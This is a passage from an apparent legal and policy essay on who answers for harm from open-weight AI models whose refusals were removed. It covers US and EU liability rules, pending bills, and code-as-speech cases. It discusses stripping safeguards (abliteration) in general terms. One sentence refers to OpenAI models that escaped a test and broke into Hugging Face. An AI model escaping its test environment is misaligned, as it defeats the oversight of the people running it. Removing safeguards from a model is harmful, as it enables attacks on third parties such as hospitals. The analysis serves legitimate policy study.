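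Without the immunity, a court would ask what the host knew. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting ISIS use their ordinary services. A host could rely on that reasoning if it knew only that some stripped models would attract criminals. Its defense would be weaker if it had ignored a complaint that a particular file was helping someone attack hospitals.

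Congress could change section 230 immunity. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm and would also alter section 230, according to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone. Her firm, Barnes & Thornburg, thinks that a law classifying AI as a product would close off section 230 arguments. Hosts would then have a strong reason to test altered models or delete any that looked risky. Deleting a model costs less than testing it, so decensored models could disappear along with those stripped of safeguards.

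### If the historian had tested her model

In a variant of this case, the historian uses a selective edit, checks that her version still refuses dangerous requests as often as the original, and publishes the results. The user has to remove the safeguards from her version himself before it will help him.

A negligence claim against her would now probably fail. Like the original developer, she supplied a model with working safeguards that somebody else removed. Her edit also made little difference, because the user could have removed the safeguards from the original just as easily. The host can cite her results as a reason for hosting the file. The developer's position changes least, because its release still made the user's alteration possible.

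The tests would have to cover hacking as well as fraud and insults. Claiming more than she had tested could expose her to a new lawsuit, since people can sue over a false factual promise about a product.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. I expect the same for modifiers, but a written record also helps the victims if it shows that the modifier found a fault and published the model anyway.

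Legislators could strengthen this incentive. VentureBeat (2025) describes the RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models. A similar shield for modifiers who publish adequate safety tests would reward careful decensoring without requiring anyone to get permission beforehand. The law would have to set a minimum standard for the tests, or modifiers could qualify by testing their models on a few easy questions.

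### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software and AI systems, even without proof of negligence. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensates natural persons. If the attack happened in Europe, the patient's family could bring a claim under the directive, but the company that owned the hospital could not.

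They would first have to get past the open-source exclusion. The directive leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially, according to a summary by IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The exclusion probably protects the historian, who doesn't charge or collect personal data. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid service is harder to classify.

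Most open-weight models may not qualify as open source. The directive's explanation of the exclusion refers to software with openly shared source code, and most open-weight models come without their training code. A developer might also argue that weights are not a product, because the European Union excludes information and source code alone. But a computer can run a weights file, so it seems closer to a program than to an e-book.

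Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. DataGuidance notes that this applies to software changes as well as physical ones. The Palo Alto startup that sells a stripped version of GLM-5.3 could easily be covered if it had European customers. The size of the edit matters much less under this rule than under the AI Act's one-third guideline.

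Where no product-safety rule settles the matter, a modification counts as substantial only if it increases or changes the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee the modification in its risk assessment. A developer that predicted abliteration could make it harder to hold the person who did it responsible. I doubt that a court would let a commercial modifier escape liability on that basis, but a clear rule for altered models would be better.

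The original developer can't reduce its liability just because a third party's wrongdoing also contributed to the harm. But the family must still prove a defect, and the developer will argue that the model was safe when it was released. The directive covers online marketplaces mainly when a consumer would reasonably think that the platform itself was supplying the product, so a host that stores free files under their uploaders' names is unlikely to be covered.

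Each country's own law still governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system.

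### What American bills would do with an altered copy

American legislators and campaigners have proposed different answers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have relied on the attorney general to enforce its duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a strict liability bill for states to adopt, and the policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a federal statute.

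| Proposal | Who answers for an altered copy |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The original developer, unless the retraining used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million |
| AI LEAD Act | The modifier, if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Whoever released the weights, for five years, if the harm was catastrophic and foreseeable |
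| Ball's draft | Whoever substantially modified the weights |

The historian's edit would have cost far less than the $10 million threshold given in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, so the original developer's duty of care would have extended to her version. This would have given developers a strong reason to consider what happens once their models' refusals are removed, and an equally strong reason not to publish the models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that liability provisions were dropped from SB 53, California's 2025 law, to get it passed.

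The AI LEAD Act makes a developer strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in foreseeable ways. If a "substantial modification" alone caused the harm, the developer is not strictly liable, and the modifier is liable as if she were the developer. But a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer authorised it or should have anticipated it. Many open-weight licences let anyone modify the model, and the industry expects abliteration. Read literally, the bill could leave the original developer responsible for the historian's edit because the edit was predictable.

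The victims would have other ways to hold her liable. The bill counts fine-tuning as part of design and treats anyone who designs or produces an AI system as a developer. The user would be liable for intentionally misusing the model. Because the definitions overlap, lawyers could spend years arguing about who made which part of the system.

A different provision lets a victim recover damages from the deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, if the developer is outside the United States, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. A clinic in Ohio that ran a Chinese model could end up paying for a fault left in it by a developer in Beijing. That would encourage businesses to check a model before using it. It might also push them towards American closed models whose makers they could sue, even when an open model was safer.

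The bill could also punish past conduct. Barnes & Thornburg points out that it would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, even over earlier harm. A new law could make a developer more careful with its next model, but the developer can't take back a model it has already released. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects more broadly that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

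The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues call the draft's liability provisions ambitious because they would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The clause suits a case like the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It suits the hospital case much less well, because the user intended the attack and it is doubtful whether the historian's version still counts as the developer's model. If "unintended" means only unintended by the developer, the clause would cover almost every crime that anyone commits with a model.

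Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also concerns harm to third parties and would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Neither proposal will help much with altered models unless its final text states when responsibility passes from the developer to whoever modified the model.

### Rewarding care without ending open release

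An advantage of liability over a ban is that regulators don't have to decide in advance which edits are acceptable. Liability distinguishes decensoring from stripping safeguards by the harm that results. Someone who decensors a model carefully has little to fear, because removing political refusals alone doesn't help anyone attack a hospital, and so there would usually be no injury to sue over.

In a commentary on SB 1047, LawAI argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a valuable system should still be worth building. The argument is fair for a closed model, whose developer charges for the benefits, but it works badly for a model that the developer gives away. Suppose an open-weight model brings users $1 billion in benefits, earns its developer $20 million and causes an expected $50 million in harm. The release is good for society, but a developer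 that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million, so it would keep the weights closed.

Joint and several liability, which LawAI recommends, makes this worse because a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. If a jury blamed the user for 80% of the hospital's loss, the historian for 15% and the developer for 5%, the developer's share would be $1.5 million. If the other two couldn't pay, the developer could owe the full $30 million. The hospital would get its money, but $28.5 million of the developer's payment would be for what the user and the historian did.

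A negligence rule therefore suits most open releases better than strict liability. A developer would pay if it skipped reasonable tests or ignored the results, but not merely because a stranger misused its model. The case for strict liability is stronger for mass-casualty weapons, because the harm is so large and a jury may not be able to judge the developer's precautions. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers only catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

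Lawsuits also fail to reach many of the people who alter models. An anonymous uploader has no address for court papers, and an American judgment may be worthless against a hobbyist in a country that won't enforce it. The remaining parties are easy to identify, such as Google, Hugging Face and the historian with her university email address, and they are also the most likely to have taken care. The Future of Life Institute tries to cover more parties in a separate product liability bill, which counts hosting a model and fine-tuning it for resale as distribution. Its strict liability bill exempts distributors. That exemption is safer for decensoring, because a host facing unlimited damages would reject altered models without looking closely at which refusals the uploader had removed.

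The encryption era doesn't show how well these liability rules would work, because the US government relied on export licences and the threat of prosecution, and victims' lawsuits played little part. PGP's spread shows that a licence couldn't recall a program, but not whether the prospect of paying damages would have changed how programmers or companies behaved. The history does suggest that a short liability period could expire before a harm is discovered. Researchers discovered the FREAK attack about 15 years after the government dropped the rules that led to it, long after a five-year period would have ended.

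Catastrophic losses are the hardest problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $200 million has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million. But the owners can lose only their $200 million, so their expected loss is $2 million. A $5 million safeguard that removed the danger would therefore cost them more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $100 million in expected harm. The threat of a larger judgment wouldn't further deter the historian, whose savings might not cover a week of the hospital's legal fees.

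Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims, up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would want to see what a model could do with its refusals removed, and might charge less if the developer had left out dangerous knowledge. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few. American nuclear law is one example of how to cover very large risks. Reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, while the law caps their total liability. That works because the government knows who runs every reactor. It could require the same of the few companies that train frontier models, but it could not do so for everyone who edits one.

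*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, compares liability, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims, and argues that the main task is to combine them. For altered models, relief matters most when the modifier is anonymous and the user has no money. A public fund could pay the patient's family before a court decides who was at fault for removing the refusal, then try to recover the cost from anyone who had been careless. Negligence claims would still be needed to get modifiers to test their files before uploading them, because the fund would not do that.

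## Are model weights protected speech?

American courts have not settled whether model weights are protected speech. The First Amendment limits how governments can restrict speech, whether through export rules, criminal law or awards of damages. If publishing weights counts as speech, any rule against publishing altered models would have to pass a constitutional test. A rule that allowed political alterations and banned others would probably face the strictest test, because officials would be sorting models by the content of their output.

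The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so Hugging Face can delete a model stripped of its safeguards and keep one stripped of political censorship, for any reason. The constitutional question arises when a government orders it to do so.

### What the encryption cases decided

The export rules of the 1990s led to three lawsuits that lawyers now cite in arguments about AI. All three concerned source code, which people can read. Before a computer can run source code, another program must translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that the computer executes.

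Philip Karn could export a cryptography textbook but not a diskette of the programs in it. The State Department told him that the text files on the diskette "can with little effort be compiled" into working software. He sued and lost in March 1996. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) assumed without deciding that the code was speech, but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the programs did, not the ideas in them. The government changed its rules while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court.

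As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In May 1999, two of three appeal judges ruled for him. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and rejected the argument that code loses its protection because it can also control a computer.

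The licensing process made the rules unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. An application that reached the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American judges view with more suspicion than almost any other limit on speech.

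Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, gave no opinion on object code and did not decide how strictly courts should examine a better-drafted rule. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool that most people want for what it does. In September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

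Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In his view, a judge should consider what the code does only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm. Martin left the lower court to decide whether the newly relaxed export rules met that standard.

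### DeCSS and the skeleton key

In 2001 another appeals court heard *Universal v. Corley*, a hacker magazine's challenge to an order to take down DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that code can be speech, because programmers can learn from reading it, and experienced ones can read even object code. But they upheld the order because the copy-protection statute applied to DeCSS only for its ability to unlock a disc. They compared the program to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it, and reasoned that a government can ban keys that open jail cells even if the ban also suppresses some slogans.

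The court rejected the magazine's argument that a program is no different from a recipe, because a cook has to read a recipe, understand it and do the work, whereas a program can carry out its task after one click. It also agreed with the trial judge that once a program like DeCSS is online, people will use it, and everyone who receives a copy can make and share more.

Much of that applies to a stripped model, so *Corley* is the most useful of these cases for a government that wants to restrict altered weights, provided it bases the restriction on what a model can do.

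### Printable guns

The newest ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. The company first sued the State Department, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. The two sides later settled. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer, and the company sued again.

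Defense Distributed lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for a unanimous panel of three that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. For other code, a court has to look at the facts: what type of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that Martin had used in *Junger*, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. She also wrote that the First Amendment does not automatically protect people who distribute ransomware or manufacturers whose defective code causes damage.

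The panel did not decide whether the gun files were speech. The company had described them only vaguely and refused the lower court's offer to let it add detail. A challenger who explained exactly what a file contained and what people learned from it might do much better. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the ruling "a new obstacle".

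Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. It argues that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its response on 25 November and that the petition was still pending on 2 December. If the Court declines the case, the protection for an altered model may depend on where in the country its publisher is.

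### Weights as machinery

Bernstein's Snuffle program filled fewer than four printed pages, which another cryptographer could read. At 1,000 numbers to a page, the weights of gpt-oss-120b would fill about 117 million pages, and someone who read them all would learn nothing about Tiananmen or nerve agents. Most of Krause's considerations also weigh against treating weights as protected speech.

| What a court would look at | Snuffle | A typical altered model |
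|---|---|---|
| Type of file | Text for people to read | Numbers that nobody can read directly |
| How people use it | To study and test an idea | To run the model |
| Who communicates with whom | One cryptographer with others | The publisher with other people's computers, mostly |
| Purpose | To explain a method and criticise the export rules | To get answers the original refused |
| What it conveys | How the method works | Very little until someone runs or analyses it |

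Snuffle also lacked a part it needed to encrypt anything, whereas a weights file is ready to use. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that the First Amendment should not protect weights, and a commentary in Lawfare also treats them as functional.

### Weights as expression

One of several arguments for protecting weights is that they are part of scientific communication. Researchers study weights with software even though they can't read them by eye, and an altered model can be the clearest proof of a claim about how refusal works. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told the US government that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. A joint comment that CDT led with Mozilla, quoted in Lawfare, warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Under Krause's approach, this argument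 should work for a researcher who publishes an altered model alongside a paper, but it is much weaker for somebody who uploads fifty stripped models with no explanation.

Another argument for protecting weights is that a language model, unlike a printed gun, produces sentences. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that those sentences are plainly expressive and that fear of them resembles earlier panics over new media. A different Lawfare commentator concludes that laws on language models regulate "pure speech". Even if the weights themselves aren't speech, restricting them could restrict speech. Ink isn't speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

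It is less clear whose speech a model's answer is. The developer didn't write it, the user hasn't seen it before, and a model has no constitutional rights. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. That right seems the best basis for a claim about decensoring, because the historian wants to read an account of June 1989 and cares little whether it is anyone's speech.

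Altering a model can also be expressive. Perplexity's staff chose the subjects and answers they used to train R1 1776, much as an encyclopedia's editors choose its contents. Abliteration involves no such choices. Someone who decensors a model by selecting training material therefore has a better claim to protection than someone who uses abliteration, even if both only wanted the model to describe history honestly.

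Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers both the argument from code and the argument from outputs. Its contributors disagreed about whether California's vetoed SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment objection to it was "quite weak". That is probably true of laws aimed at catastrophic harm. A law aimed at what models say about politics would face a stronger objection, even if a court decided that the weights themselves were not speech. Similarly, a government that seized printing presses only from its critics would be censoring those critics, even though a press is a machine.

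### How strictly a court would look

If a court decided that the First Amendment didn't cover a weights file, the government would need little more than a rational reason to restrict it. Otherwise, the test depends mainly on whether the restriction is content-neutral or content-based.

A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker is saying. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules. The rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The court in *Corley* applied this test and upheld the copy-protection law.

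A ban on loudspeakers for political speeches is content-based, because an officer has to listen to the speech to know whether it is illegal. Courts then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the ban serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments usually fail this test. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a rule whose text sorts speech by subject is content-based even if the motive is harmless. A rule that favours one side of an argument is even harder to defend.

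### Three rules for altered models

Suppose Congress considered three bills. The first would ban publishing any model that had its refusals removed. The second would ban publishing any model, altered or not, that scored above a set limit on tests of how much it could help with mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. The third would ban removing refusals, except refusals on political topics.

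| Bill | Likely test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all refusal removal | Intermediate, possibly strict | Covers far more than the dangerous models |
| Ban based on measured dangerous capability | Intermediate, possibly strict for written advice | The government must prove the danger and that the ban reduces it |
| Ban with an exception for political decensoring | Strict | Officials must decide which answers are political |

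Although the ban on all refusal removal looks neutral because it applies to every subject, it would stop the historian from sharing a model that discusses Tiananmen, even if the model was too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Suppose a host carries 6,500 altered models and 50 of them are dangerous. The ban would remove all 6,500, which is hard to describe as no more than necessary. An American government would also be enforcing restrictions that Beijing ordered. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans write to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, and this ban would restrict them more.

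The capability ban is the most likely of the three to survive a constitutional challenge. Like the DVD order, it depends on what the file can do, so it would not apply to a decensored model with little dangerous ability. The case for it is strongest for hacking, because a model working as an agent can break into a computer without anyone reading its output. The case is weaker for biology, where the possible harm is worst, because a model's instructions for growing a pathogen have no effect until a person understands them and acts on them, much like the cook with the recipe in *Corley*. A challenger would say that the government was punishing the model's publisher for the content of those instructions.

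A ban covering biology could still survive strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to terrorist organisations, even though it accepted that the law restricted speech based on its content. However, that law covered people who worked with a terrorist group, and somebody who posts weights publicly isn't working with anyone in particular.

Under the standard Martin applied, the government would also have to show that its ban would reduce the harm. If a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable model, a judge could reasonably ask what banning the American one would achieve. The government would need test results showing how much the American model added to what was already public.

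The bill with the political exception is the most open to a free-speech challenge, though it comes closest to what many people want. Officials applying it would have to read a model's new answers and decide whether they were about politics. They would disagree about borderline cases such as advice on getting round internet controls. If the exception covered only censorship by China, it would favour critics of one government over critics of others. It would also exclude Llama's refusal to write a flyer against Xi Jinping, because no Chinese official ordered that refusal.

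Winning a lawsuit over such an exception might not even help the historian. A 1991 law banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unlawfully favoured one subject. It struck out the exemption and left the ban in place. A court that did the same here would strike out the political exception and leave a ban on removing any refusals.

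### Drafting around the problem

A legislature can protect decensoring without mentioning politics. It could ban the release of models with a measured dangerous capability and leave all other alterations unregulated. If it also wanted a rule for people who modify models, it could permit every change that leaves refusals of specified dangerous requests in place. The historian's careful edit would qualify, as would edits unrelated to politics, such as making a model ruder or better at poetry. This is safer than listing history and government as protected subjects, the way the Wassenaar exemptions list vulnerability reporting, because nobody would have to classify the model's new answers by subject. The list of dangerous requests would still refer to content, so it should be short and confined to serious harm.

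Any system of approval before release would also need better procedures than those in *Bernstein*. Fletcher looked for a short fixed deadline and prompt court review. A limit such as 30% of the tasks in a published type of test gives officials much less discretion than a power to refuse whatever seems contrary to the national interest. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could be challenged on these grounds if its deadlines or criteria were loose, at least if a court accepted that releasing weights is expressive.

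### Free expression in Europe

European judges would approach the same three bills differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, as does the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Governments may restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security or preventing crime, and the European Court of Human Rights weighs whether it is proportionate. The court has held since 1990 that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting information as well as the content, so a publisher of weights would not have to prove first that a file of numbers is speech.

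A rule that explicitly permits removing political censorship would be less risky in Europe, where a rule can distinguish speech by content without almost certainly being struck down, and where political expression already gets the strongest protection. A ban on removing any kind of refusal could still fail there for being too broad. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after a Turkish judge blocked all of Google Sites to stop access to one website that insulted the memory of Atatürk. The order also blocked a student's academic pages.
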